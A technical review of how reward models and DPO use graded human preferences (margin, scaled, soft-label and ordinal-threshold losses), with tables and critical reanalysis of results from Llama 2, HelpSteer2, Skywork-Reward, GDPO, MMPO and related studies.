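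Learning the thresholds and the rewards together leaves the overall scale undetermined. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap already lies in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same increasing factor lowers the loss towards zero. This happens because the noise stays the same size, so it matters less as the scale grows. For example, with a reward gap of 1 and thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, the probability of the correct rating is 0.24. Doubling all three values raises it to 0.46, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99.

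They therefore add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. λ then controls the size of the learned gaps, so the method still requires a manual choice. The penalty also cannot bound Δ for a pair whose only rating is the highest one, because with the thresholds fixed, that pair's loss still falls as Δ grows.

The method must also keep the thresholds in order. It computes each positive threshold by adding the exponential of a free parameter to the previous threshold, which ensures that each is larger than the last. In the symmetric version, the negative thresholds mirror the positive ones. Symmetry is the natural choice when the names A and B are arbitrary, because swapping the responses should reverse the rating. Asymmetric thresholds could capture a bias towards the response in one position, but the model of preferences would then include that bias.

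The all-threshold loss is an alternative that treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the logistic losses. If n thresholds lie below the observed rating, the slope is the sum of σ(Δ − ζ) over all thresholds, minus n. The optimal gap for "slightly better" in the table is 1.20 with this loss, instead of 1.0. Large errors produce steeper slopes because they violate more thresholds. The paper's rule for this loss numbers the positive ratings differently from its likelihood formula. Following the rule literally would give "slightly better" the same interval as "about equal", so implementers need to shift the index.

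Afsharrad and colleagues write out a DPO version by substituting the implicit reward, but they do not test it. At β = 0.1, the thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 would correspond to log-ratio differences of 5 and 15 nats, with the optimum at 10. Both β and the penalty on the thresholds would then affect how far the policy moves from the reference model.

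## What experiments on reward models found

Most experiments on these losses report pairwise accuracy, which does not measure the size of the reward gap. Two losses can therefore produce very different rewards but almost the same accuracy. Accuracy also changed little when Liu, Pan and colleagues added ties and when Wu swapped a small share of labels.

### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for its Llama 2 assistant on 2.9 million comparisons, about half of them its own. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that subtracting a margin based on the annotator's rating can improve the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on the pairs with the largest margins, those whose responses differ clearly.

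The margin also split rewards into two groups, particularly when it was large. This could make the rewards less useful for reinforcement learning, because two good responses in the upper group may receive nearly the same reward. Before reinforcement learning, Meta whitened the scores, shifting and rescaling them to a standard mean and spread. Whitening removes differences in overall scale but leaves the two groups in place.

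The table gives the accuracy of the two final models, each on test pairs of its own kind.

| Grade of the preferred response | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Stronger preferences are easier to predict, and Meta's annotators agreed more often on them. Hard labels therefore contain some information about strength. If the helpfulness model's confidence matched its accuracy within each grade, its reward gap would be about logit(0.807) = 1.43 for "significantly better" and logit(0.547) = 0.19 for "negligibly better". A network can learn this difference without a margin if it sees enough data to tell which kinds of pairs get consistent labels.

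That may explain why Meta later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team removed this term because its benefit diminished as the dataset grew, but kept the rest of the reward-model loss. The team had also added a new step for some prompts, in which annotators edited the chosen response to improve it. This gave a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected responses. Such a ranking contains some graded information without any rating, because the gap between the edited and rejected responses is the sum of the other two gaps.

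Meta's decision applies to very large datasets, and margins could still help when data are scarce. But Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce graded ratings to a winner and a loser, which discards preference strength.

### Soft labels and margins on doubtful pairs

*Llama 2* applied the same remedy to all its data, while *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested incorrect, ambiguous and normal preference pairs separately. For incorrect pairs, either reversing the labels or replacing them with soft labels reduced the damage. Reversing the labels also made the model converge faster on validation data.

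On ambiguous pairs, a margin slightly helped the model distinguish similar responses, but soft labels did not. The team therefore added an adaptive margin to the loss for all its data.

The interpolated loss should produce this result for soft labels, because a label near 0.5 trains the reward gap towards zero. A gap near zero is a failure only if one response really is better.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also favours adaptive margins. It sets the margin from the reward model's confidence, which costs less than asking people for ratings, and reports better reward accuracy and downstream task performance. It warns that a badly chosen margin can penalise subtle differences in quality too heavily.

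### Plain, margin and scaled losses on the same pairs

NVIDIA ran a more controlled comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses and graded the winner as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie. The team averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded the result. It then discarded pairs whose three grades spanned more than two points and pairs whose rounded average was zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

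These rules removed every pair on which the three retained annotators disagreed about the winner. Because the scale has no zero, opposing grades can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and any mixture of those rounds to zero. The experiment therefore compares the losses on unanimous pairs, for which the plain, margin and scaled losses all have no finite optimal reward gap, and does not test how they handle disagreement between annotators.

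The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for one pass over the data, because longer training caused overfitting and a drastic rise in validation loss. It measured accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in four categories. One category, Chat Hard, contrasts good responses with great ones. The overall score is the mean of the four category scores.

| Loss | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Overall, starting from the rating model |
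|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

For the last column, the team started from a model it had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. That model scored 93.0 before further training, and only training with the scaled loss improved on that score.

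When the model already ranks a "much better" pair correctly with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss and 0.31 for the plain loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss can lead the model away from correct predictions, but its slope still widens the gap, as the next table shows for pairs of strength 3.

| Reward gap | Plain slope | Margin slope | Scaled slope |
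|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.95 | −1.00 | −2.86 |
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.88 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

At a reward gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses have gradients of almost equal size. At −3, the scaled loss's gradient is nearly three times as large, while at 3 the margin loss keeps widening a gap that is already large. The scaled loss therefore focuses training more on strong preferences that the model has misranked, which is a more likely reason for its higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that it also helps by giving less weight to slight preferences, on which annotators make more mistakes.

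The lead of 1.2 points is still small. If all 2,985 tasks counted equally, a score of 92 per cent would have a standard error of about 0.5 points from the choice of tasks alone. The team also tried three learning rates, with up to four checkpoints for each, and reported the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score, so the published figures are somewhat too high. When the team retrained its best scaled model without 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3.

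Collecting preference strength directly mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on preferences and strengths derived from separate ratings of each response. With the scaled loss and the same starting model, it scored 92.9, compared with 93.7 for the model trained on directly collected ones. One reason may be that equal ratings can hide a preference, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of pairs with the same rating.

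### Skywork's test of eight losses

In *Skywork-Reward*, published the same month, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-27B with each of eight losses for two passes over about 80,000 pairs. They found no benefit from changing the loss.

| Loss | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 |
| Bradley-Terry with the gap divided by a temperature | 93.7 |
| Focal (extra weight on pairs the model finds hard) | 93.6 |
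| Focal with a penalty for near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge with a constant margin | 93.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a modified logarithm | 92.9 |
| Squared error with a constant target gap | 92.3 |
| Separate cross-entropy for each response | 87.6 |

None of these losses uses a soft label or a margin based on ratings, so the experiment does not test whether using preference strength helps. Its data would also have suited hard labels. About 73 per cent of the pairs came from a synthetic collection that paired the responses another reward model scored highest and lowest out of five, so the winner should usually be clear.

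The plain loss had the highest average score but did not lead in any of the four categories. Dividing the reward gap by a temperature should only rescale the rewards if training reaches the same fit, but it lowered the Chat score from 95.8 to 94.3. Differences of that size can evidently arise from how training proceeds.

The last loss in the table did poorly, with chat accuracy falling to 74.9 per cent, and the reason is clearer. This loss pushes the score of every chosen response above zero and the score of every rejected response below zero, but preference labels only rank responses to the same prompt. A rejected answer to an easy question can be better than the chosen answer to a hard one.

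Changes to the data had larger effects than most changes to the loss. RewardBench's maintainers warned Liu and colleagues at Skywork that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Removing those prompts raised the plain model's score to 94.3, although removing test prompts from training data would normally lower it. Filtering the data further, to 66,000 pairs, raised it to 96.3. The Skywork team did not know whether the second gain came from better rewards or from overfitting to the benchmark.

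### Margin against soft labels in 2026

In March 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues published the most direct test of soft labels against margins. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on two NVIDIA datasets with graded preferences, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. They compared their own ordered-threshold losses with the margin loss, the scaled loss and the interpolated loss, which used a soft label assigned to each grade.

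Each cell below shows the RewardBench average, then the total score on RM-Bench, which is designed to test sensitivity to subtle content differences and to style.

| Data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordered thresholds, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 / 65.7 | 75.7 / 62.1 | 72.2 / 58.8 | 84.3 / 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 / 60.7 | 80.0 / 63.0 | 69.4 / 53.5 | 77.9 / 64.7 |
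| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 / 62.5 | 78.1 / 60.5 | 80.7 / 62.7 | 76.8 / 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.1 / 67.3 | 80.5 / 67.1 | 80.7 / 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 / 62.0 | 75.6 / 58.4 | 69.9 / 58.3 | 74.9 / 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 / 60.9 | 73.0 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 58.7 | 76.4 / 61.5 |
| Mean | 75.4 / 62.8 | 76.8 / 62.0 | 73.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 63.8 |

The margin loss beat soft labels in four of the six settings on both benchmarks. On RewardBench it led by 1.6 points on average, but the lead varied so much between settings that its standard error is about 1.9. The average of 69.4 reported for soft labels with Mistral and HelpSteer2 appears to be wrong, because the four category scores average 71.9. Correcting it would raise the soft-label mean to 74.2 but would not change the number of wins.

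The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five settings on RewardBench but in only two on RM-Bench. The best loss also depends on the base model. On RewardBench, with HelpSteer2 data, soft labels ranked last of these four losses for Mistral but first for Zephyr, even though Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. With HelpSteer3 data, soft labels did much better with Llama than with either of the other two base models.

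Much of the variation comes from the safety category, where soft-label models trained on HelpSteer2 scored 56.9 per cent with Mistral and 81.9 per cent with Zephyr. Wang and colleagues state that their HelpSteer2 preference data contain no unsafe prompts or responses, so these scores measure how the models happen to generalise to material they were not trained on. On RM-Bench, every method scored between 50 and 60 per cent in mathematics, close to chance, so these scores are of little use for comparing the methods.

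Afsharrad and colleagues' results modestly favour the symmetric version of their ordinal loss, but don't support their claim that their ordinal methods consistently match or exceed the others. The symmetric version beat the margin, scaled and soft-label losses in three of six settings on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench, though with Zephyr and HelpSteer2 it tied for the lowest RewardBench average of all the methods tested. The asymmetric version beat all three of the older losses in only one of the twelve comparisons, and the all-threshold loss did so in two. Their RewardBench means were 75.1 and 75.3, both below that of the scaled loss.

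In a noise experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted a chosen share of the training grades up or down by one step and retrained the symmetric Llama model on HelpSteer2. The RewardBench average was 84.3 with no grades shifted, 80.8 with 75 per cent shifted and 84.6 with all shifted. More noise should not improve the model, so differences of three or four points can arise by chance. The researchers describe these scores as not meaningfully different from the baseline, yet several of the leads in the main comparison are smaller than these differences.

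They present the shift experiment as evidence of robustness, but the noise was mild. Moving a grade by one step can turn "slightly better" into a tie but cannot make the other response the winner. Replacing grades with random ones did more harm, lowering the average to 80.4 when they replaced a quarter of the grades and to 75.7 when they replaced half.

All the main runs used a single random seed. The ordinal losses may have received more tuning, because the researchers adjusted the penalty on the thresholds for each base model and dataset, while the paper lists only one example set of margins, weights and soft labels. The main tables include no model trained with the plain hard-label loss, so readers can compare ways of using preference strength but can't tell whether using it helped.

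### Predicting how strong a preference is

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the gap predicts the annotator's grade, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. They trained Llama models for five passes over HelpSteer2 with the margin, scaled and interpolated losses. They then froze the models and fitted thresholds that divide the gaps into seven intervals, one for each grade from −3 to 3, where 0 is a tie. A pair's predicted grade is the one whose interval contains its gap. The ordinal model learned its thresholds during training instead.

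| Loss | Mean error in grades, training pairs | Mean error, held-out pairs | Exact grade, held-out | Within one grade | Within two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 1.61 | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Margin | 0.99 | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Scaled | 1.32 | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Ordered thresholds, joint training | 0.44 | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |

Soft labels had the lowest held-out error of the three older losses, although they had the lowest mean accuracy in the main comparison. They made fewer errors of three grades or more, but did not identify the exact grade more often than the margin loss did. This fits the theory, because only the interpolated loss has a finite optimal gap for a pair with a single label.

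Comparing training pairs with held-out pairs suggests the same conclusion. The error on held-out pairs was more than double the training error for the margin loss and double for the scaled loss, but only 7 per cent higher for soft labels. Five passes is a lot for this dataset, since Wang and colleagues saw overfitting after one. The researchers also fitted the thresholds to the training pairs, where overfitting had already distorted the gaps. Fitting them to separate data would have been a fairer test.

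Even the soft-label result is poor in absolute terms. Given the shares and spread of grades that Wang and colleagues report for the data, always guessing a tie would give a mean error of about 1.4, which is lower than the error of all three frozen models. Picking one of the seven grades at random would give about 2.1, roughly the result for the margin loss and better than the scaled loss. These results don't show that the losses preserve no information about strength, because the thresholds may have failed to transfer to new pairs.

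Joint ordinal training reduced the error by about a quarter compared with always guessing a tie. The test favours this method, which was trained on the same likelihood that the researchers used to fit the other models' thresholds. The method did better on HelpSteer3, where it predicted about 55 per cent of validation grades exactly and 85 per cent within one step.

### Smaller errors or smaller rewards

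Afsharrad and colleagues compared a plain Bradley-Terry model with the symmetric ordinal model, both based on Llama and trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 pairs and the ordinal model 282. The study's largest improvement was in the mean gap in favour of the wrong response on misranked pairs, which fell by 87 per cent, from 3.83 to 0.50. The researchers interpret the smaller gap as better calibration and a safer reward for reinforcement learning.

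Rescaling the rewards changes the mean gap but not the number of errors, and only the ordinal loss has a penalty that limits the scale. When the researchers removed this penalty in another experiment, both the thresholds and the rewards grew throughout training.

A difference in reward scale could account for nearly all of the fall in mean error. The plain model's largest errors were about 20, or 5.2 times its mean error, and the ordinal model's were about 2.5, or 5.0 times its mean. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its mean error to 0.50 and its largest errors to about 2.6, close to the ordinal model's. The plain model would still make 433 errors.

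Dividing each model's errors by its typical reward gap on correctly ranked pairs would correct for the difference in reward scale. If the ordinal model's errors were still smaller, it would be less confident when wrong. Otherwise the difference would matter little, because multiplying β by 7.6 has the same effect on the policy as dividing the plain model's rewards by 7.6.

The fall in the number of errors is better evidence for the ordinal loss, and it is the study's only comparison with a plain hard-label model. However, 282 errors in 2,985 tasks would mean an accuracy of 90.6 per cent, while the same method's RewardBench average in the main table is 84.3. The average weights categories equally despite their different sizes, which may explain part of the discrepancy, and the researchers may have used a different checkpoint. They also did not measure error sizes for the soft-label model,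 whose loss limits the reward gap without thresholds.

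## What experiments on DPO found

Most experiments on DPO score the text a trained policy generates rather than its ranking of fixed pairs, so the size of the reward gap and the value of β both affect the results. Several published comparisons change β or another scale setting along with the loss, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the loss.

### Interpolated labels against hard labels

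*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tests interpolation most directly. The researchers had PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, compare pairs of responses and used its probabilities as soft labels. They used these probabilities to train with cDPO and GDPO, but gave DPO only PaLM 2-L's preferred response in each pair. All three methods started from the same fine-tuned copy of PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model in the same family.

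Labels on popular datasets clustered near certainty, so the team built new pairs with less certain preferences. One dataset, Plasma Plan, contains step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. Each training pair sets a human-written plan against one by PaLM 2-L. A "skewed" version leaves out pairs with labels of about 0.8 and above, and a "stairs" version contains more pairs at lower confidence levels. PaLM 2-L then judged the trained models' outputs against its own responses. The table shows each model's win rate in per cent.

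| Training data | Before preference training | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 62.6 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 62.8 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plasma Plan | 47.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 47.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| Plasma Plan, stairs | 47.7 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

cDPO always improved on its starting model, but it trailed DPO by 7 points on Plasma Plan and by 16 on the skewed version. The researchers conclude that cDPO does badly when most labels are only modestly confident.

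The other results support the finding that cDPO trails DPO on Plasma Plan, but not that the gap widens on the skewed data. When GPT-4 wrote the opposing plans, removing the confident pairs raised cDPO's win rate from 35.7 to 44.6 per cent. When the trained model was Google's Gemma 7B, removing them lowered cDPO's win rate from 74.3 to 73.5 per cent and DPO's from 79.6 to 78.6. Across the three versions of Plasma Plan, cDPO trailed DPO by 4 to 5 percentage points with Gemma 7B and by 7 to 8 with Gemma 2B.

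On the original response pairs, where most labels were near 1 or near 0.5, cDPO and DPO performed about equally well. cDPO won 23.1 per cent of comparisons on summaries, compared with 22.9 per cent for DPO, and 83.7 per cent on helpfulness, compared with 84.8 per cent. Both won 66.5 per cent on harmlessness. When models were trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, cDPO led DPO by one to two points on each.

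GDPO beats DPO by less than DPO beats cDPO. On Plasma Plan, GDPO's lead amounts to 20 of the 861 test prompts. The researchers report that GDPO's improvements are statistically significant, but they trained each model only once, so their test accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

### Good classification and weaker generation

cDPO's weaker plans did not come from a poor ranking of responses. The team also used each policy's implicit reward to predict which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. DPO was right 94.0 per cent of the time on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6 per cent when one plan came from GPT-4 and 66.3 per cent when one came from GPT-3.5. cDPO had the best average accuracy over the three test sets, and GDPO fell between the two on the unfamiliar pairs.

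The researchers also tracked reward gaps during training on Plasma Plan and Anthropic Harmless. DPO widened the gap the most and sharply lowered the probabilities of both responses relative to the reference model. cDPO lowered these probabilities less, and GDPO's gap grew only moderately. These results match the losses' optimal gaps, which are finite for cDPO and infinite for DPO.

An appendix derives a tighter error bound for GDPO than for DPO. The proof assumes that GDPO's learned gap equals DPO's multiplied by 2p − 1. This holds approximately early in training if both use the same β, but after long training GDPO's gaps on weak preferences would exceed DPO's, so the bound does not explain GDPO's results in general.

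cDPO classified well but generated weak responses, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the two tasks. cDPO fits the preference probabilities, whereas they generated text greedily, always choosing the most likely next token. Accurate reward gaps may be too small to overturn the reference model's preference for a mediocre response.

In a toy problem with 100 actions, cDPO left a low-reward action as the most likely, while DPO and GDPO moved probability to actions with higher reward. The researchers drew 500,000 training examples from a distribution with peaks at the 20th and 70th actions. The true reward was a linear function of the action's position. They fitted rewards with each loss and computed the policy as the data distribution multiplied by the exponential of the learned reward.

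But this formula gives the best policy for β = 1, so the result depends on that choice of β as well as on the loss. Suppose a low-reward action is 20 times as common in the data as a high-reward one, and the true reward gap is 2. At β = 1, the policy's odds for the better action are e²/20 ≈ 0.37, so greedy selection picks the worse one. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the odds to e⁴/20 ≈ 2.7, and greedy selection then picks the better one. Accurate gaps can therefore produce good greedy choices if β is small enough.

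DPO's success in the toy problem also depends on its labels, which always marked the action with the higher reward as preferred. This is probably why DPO learned larger gaps than cDPO. The 100 actions form only 4,950 distinct pairs, so if DPO had instead received a randomly drawn vote for each comparison, conflicting votes on repeated pairs would have trained it towards the same gaps as cDPO.

The analogy with language is also loose, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which does not always produce the most likely whole response.

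### Whether β held cDPO back

Alternatively, cDPO may have changed the policy too little at the β the researchers chose. On Plasma Plan and the Anthropic data, they used β = 0.1 for DPO and cDPO and 0.3 for GDPO. The 0.1 value came from Rafailov and colleagues' original work on DPO. On Reddit summaries, they used 0.5 for all three methods. They report a search over β from 0.1 to 0.5 on Plasma Plan for DPO and GDPO, but none for cDPO. DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest value tried, so a lower β might have suited DPO too.

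GDPO's larger β more than offsets its factor of 2p − 1 on many pairs. At p = 0.75, GDPO with β = 0.3 has the same loss as ordinary DPO with β = 0.15. The table gives the slope of each loss with respect to the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so that losses with different values of β can be compared.

| Log-ratio difference | DPO, β = 0.1 | cDPO, β = 0.1 | GDPO, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
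| 0 | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.075 |
| 11 nats | −0.025 | 0 | −0.024 |
| 30 nats | −0.005 | +0.020 | −0.002 |

At the start, GDPO's slope is three times as steep as cDPO's. At 11 nats, cDPO has reached its optimum, while the other two losses still push the responses apart with nearly equal force. Lowering β would raise cDPO's optimum but flatten its initial slope, so a fair search would also need to vary the learning rate or training length.

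An experiment with noisy labels tests this indirectly. The team mixed each soft label with its reversal, giving the reversal a weight of 10, 20 or 30 per cent. For a pair with p = 0.75, this lowers the optimal gap from 1.10 to 0.85, 0.62 and 0.41. cDPO's win rate fell from 76.0 per cent to 73.3, 72.1 and 71.9. Plans were therefore worse when the gaps were smaller, as expected under the alternative explanation. If the trend continued above 1.10, halving β would add about 6 points and recover most of the 7-point deficit, though this is a rough projection from only four training runs.

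GDPO's results count against an explanation based on distance alone. Its plans won more often than DPO's, but its reward gap grew less, even though its β was three times as large. If the plotted gaps include β, as the paper's definition does, GDPO moved the two responses less than a third as far apart as DPO did. In that case, how a loss distributes its changes across pairs must also matter.

The length of the plans may also have contributed, since the judge was instructed to look for complete and informative plans and the win rates do not control for length. For the goal "grab other dirty laundry", the published example plans have six steps for DPO, three for cDPO and seven for GDPO. For "accept survey hit", the counts are eight, six and eleven, but these are only two prompts.

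PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, wrote the opposing responses, selected the best of four late checkpoints and judged the final outputs. Because the same model labelled the data and judged the outputs, the evaluation favours whichever policy most closely matches PaLM 2-L's preferences and does not reward caution about labels that PaLM 2-L got wrong. In a separate check on 861 pairs of plans, PaLM 2-L agreed with human judgements 81.3 per cent of the time.

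The case for a basic conflict between accurate preference probabilities and good generation is therefore weak. The experiments show that cDPO performed worse at the β the team used, but they don't show that it would perform worse at its own best setting. The comparison of geometric IPO (GIPO) with ordinary IPO has a similar problem, because GIPO used half of IPO's β on every dataset. This makes the log-ratio difference at GIPO's optimum at least twice that at IPO's.

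### Soft targets from differences in quality

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO) reaches a more favourable conclusion about soft labels. MMPO computes a label p = σ(γm) from the difference m between two quality scores and uses the interpolated loss. It does not subtract a margin, despite its name. Applied to DPO, MMPO is cDPO with a separate label for each pair, although the paper uses the name cDPO only for one constant label.

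The researchers trained models on UltraFeedback with GPT-4's ratings, and on SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, with readers' votes. The table shows scores on MT-bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Model and training data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
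| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

MMPO's clearest gains came from training on the Reddit votes, where DPO made Gemma 7B worse than before preference training. The differences on UltraFeedback are harder to trust. When the team removed only tied pairs, about 6 per cent of the data, DPO's score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Tied pairs contain no information about which response is better, so a drop this large suggests that ordinary variation between runs could exceed MMPO's lead of 0.13.

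Using the same soft label for every pair did worse than using hard labels. Gemma 7B scored 7.12 whether the winner's target was 0.9 or 0.8. A constant soft label limits the learned reward gaps but doesn't distinguish close pairs from clear ones, so this result does not contradict the better scores for labels that vary between pairs.

In the third pass over UltraFeedback, DPO's average reward gap on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell, while MMPO's gap stayed moderate and its score rose. The same contrast appeared when the team used separate reward models to select the best of many responses. Scores with the ordinary reward models peaked at 64 candidates, while scores with the MMPO models kept improving up to 256.

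MMPO was also better calibrated than DPO on a collection of older preference datasets. Its expected calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was much lower. DPO was overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others. MMPO also ranked more of these pairs correctly, 67.7 per cent against 58.3, so its better calibration may be partly due to better ranking. Rescaling DPO's reward gaps on held-out data would show how much of the remaining calibration advantage was due to scale.

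The coefficient γ probably explains much of the disagreement with the Plasma Plan results. The optimal log-ratio difference in MMPO is γm/β, so raising γ has the same effect on the optimum as lowering β. The MMPO team tuned γ on validation accuracy, which does not measure generation directly but could still help them find a suitable scale for the soft targets. The Plasma Plan experiments used PaLM 2-L's probabilities as labels without such an adjustment, and with no reported search over β for cDPO.

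Selecting checkpoints may also have helped DPO on Plasma Plan. The researchers chose among late checkpoints from before responses became too long, which reduces the harm from overfitting. MMPO's advantage was clearest after DPO had begun to overfit.

Noisy labels are a less convincing explanation. They would account for MMPO's large gain on Reddit votes, but when 30 per cent of the Plasma Plan labels were reversed, DPO still did better than cDPO, with win rates falling to 79.6 and 70.6 per cent respectively.

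### Margins from scores and from comparisons

ODPO subtracts a margin based on a score difference. Amini and colleagues tested it by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They plotted each trained model's average reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model has a higher reward without a higher divergence. Comparing both measures is better than comparing reward alone, because a method can't come out ahead just by moving the policy further from the starting model.

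In the film-review task, ODPO accounted for 100 per cent of the models on the frontier with 5,000 preference pairs, 66 per cent with 7,500 and 100 per cent with 10,000. In a second task, reducing toxic text, its share was 100 per cent with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57 per cent with 10,000. The researchers conclude that ODPO helps most when data are limited, but only the toxicity results fit that pattern. These shares also do not measure how far apart the two methods were.

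In the film-review task, one sentiment classifier determined the preferences, the margins and the final reward. The experiment therefore tests whether the loss can use exact information about preference strength. On a summarisation task, Amini and colleagues set the margin from human ratings, which are noisier. Averaged across sampling temperatures, ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did.

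Chittepu and colleagues used comparisons of which preference is stronger instead of ratings. On UltraFeedback, their method outperformed plain DPO, DPO with a fixed margin and DPO with margins taken from the dataset's own scores. They also found that ranking more weak preferences correctly at the expense of strong ones could raise test accuracy but make the model's responses worse. Pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, but an error on a strong preference may harm the responses more than an error on a weak one.

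This trade-off resembles cDPO's results on Plasma Plan, but the same mechanism is unlikely to explain both. Early in training, cDPO gives weak preferences less influence than DPO. If it had only shifted weight from weak pairs to strong ones, its classification should have become worse and its generation better.

### Fixed margins on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues compared margin methods with plain DPO on NVIDIA's graded human preferences. They trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and used a Skywork reward model to judge the models' responses. Their best method, ULNM-DPO-WR, combines a rating-based margin with division by response length and a learned scale for each prompt. It beat plain DPO on 68.0 per cent of 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.3 per cent of another 800.

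Their other runs help separate the effects of these changes. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter models' win rates against plain DPO, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Changes to DPO | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margin and learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margin and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margin, length normalisation and learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

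The margin alone accounts for less than a third of the lead on the 800 prompts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its win rate there is 51.4 to 58.2 per cent, but the interval for the difference in average reward includes zero. The margin made almost no difference with the smaller Llama model, where it won 50.5 and 50.6 per cent of comparisons on the two sets.

Results on other tests were also mixed. On HelpSteer2, DPO with the margin won 52.2 per cent of comparisons, with an interval from 45.8 to 58.7. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared each 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 Turbo. After an adjustment for length, DPO with the margin scored 15.7 per cent, plain DPO 16.4, and DPO with margins reduced by a quarter 17.3. A rating-based margin may help the larger model on data like its training set, but there is little evidence of a general improvement.

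Most of the headline gain appeared when the method used the learned scale and length normalisation together. In a direct comparison, the full method beat the version without a learned scale 57.7 per cent of the time. Without length normalisation, the learned scale added only one point, but that run used the smaller model's scale, so the difference may not come from length normalisation alone. The researchers did not test the full method without a margin. The ratings also helped determine the learned scale, so removing the margin from the final loss would not remove all information about preference strength.

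Khorasani and colleagues also reran MMPO on HelpSteer3, where it did worse than plain DPO with the larger model. It won 48.9 per cent of comparisons on the 400 prompts and 45.8 per cent on the 800. They had tried values of γ from 0.3 to 2.2 with the smaller model and selected 2.2, which gives the targets closest to hard labels. The target probabilities at that value are 0.900, 0.988 and 0.999 for the three grades of preference.

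The table compares the slopes of this loss with those of the fixed-margin loss, which subtracts 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade.

| Grade of the preferred response | Margin, Δ = 0 | Soft target, Δ = 0 | Margin, Δ = 2 | Soft target, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | −0.73 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| Better | −0.88 | −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.11 |
| Much better | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.73 | −0.12 |

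At the start of training, both losses give the three grades similar relative weights, and the AdamW optimiser that Khorasani and colleagues used cancels most of the overall difference in scale between the losses. Once the learned reward gap reaches 2, the soft target has almost stopped training on slight preferences, while the margin loss still widens the gap for strong ones. The final models saw only about 19,200 of the 36,299 training comparisons, so it is uncertain how often gaps grew this large.

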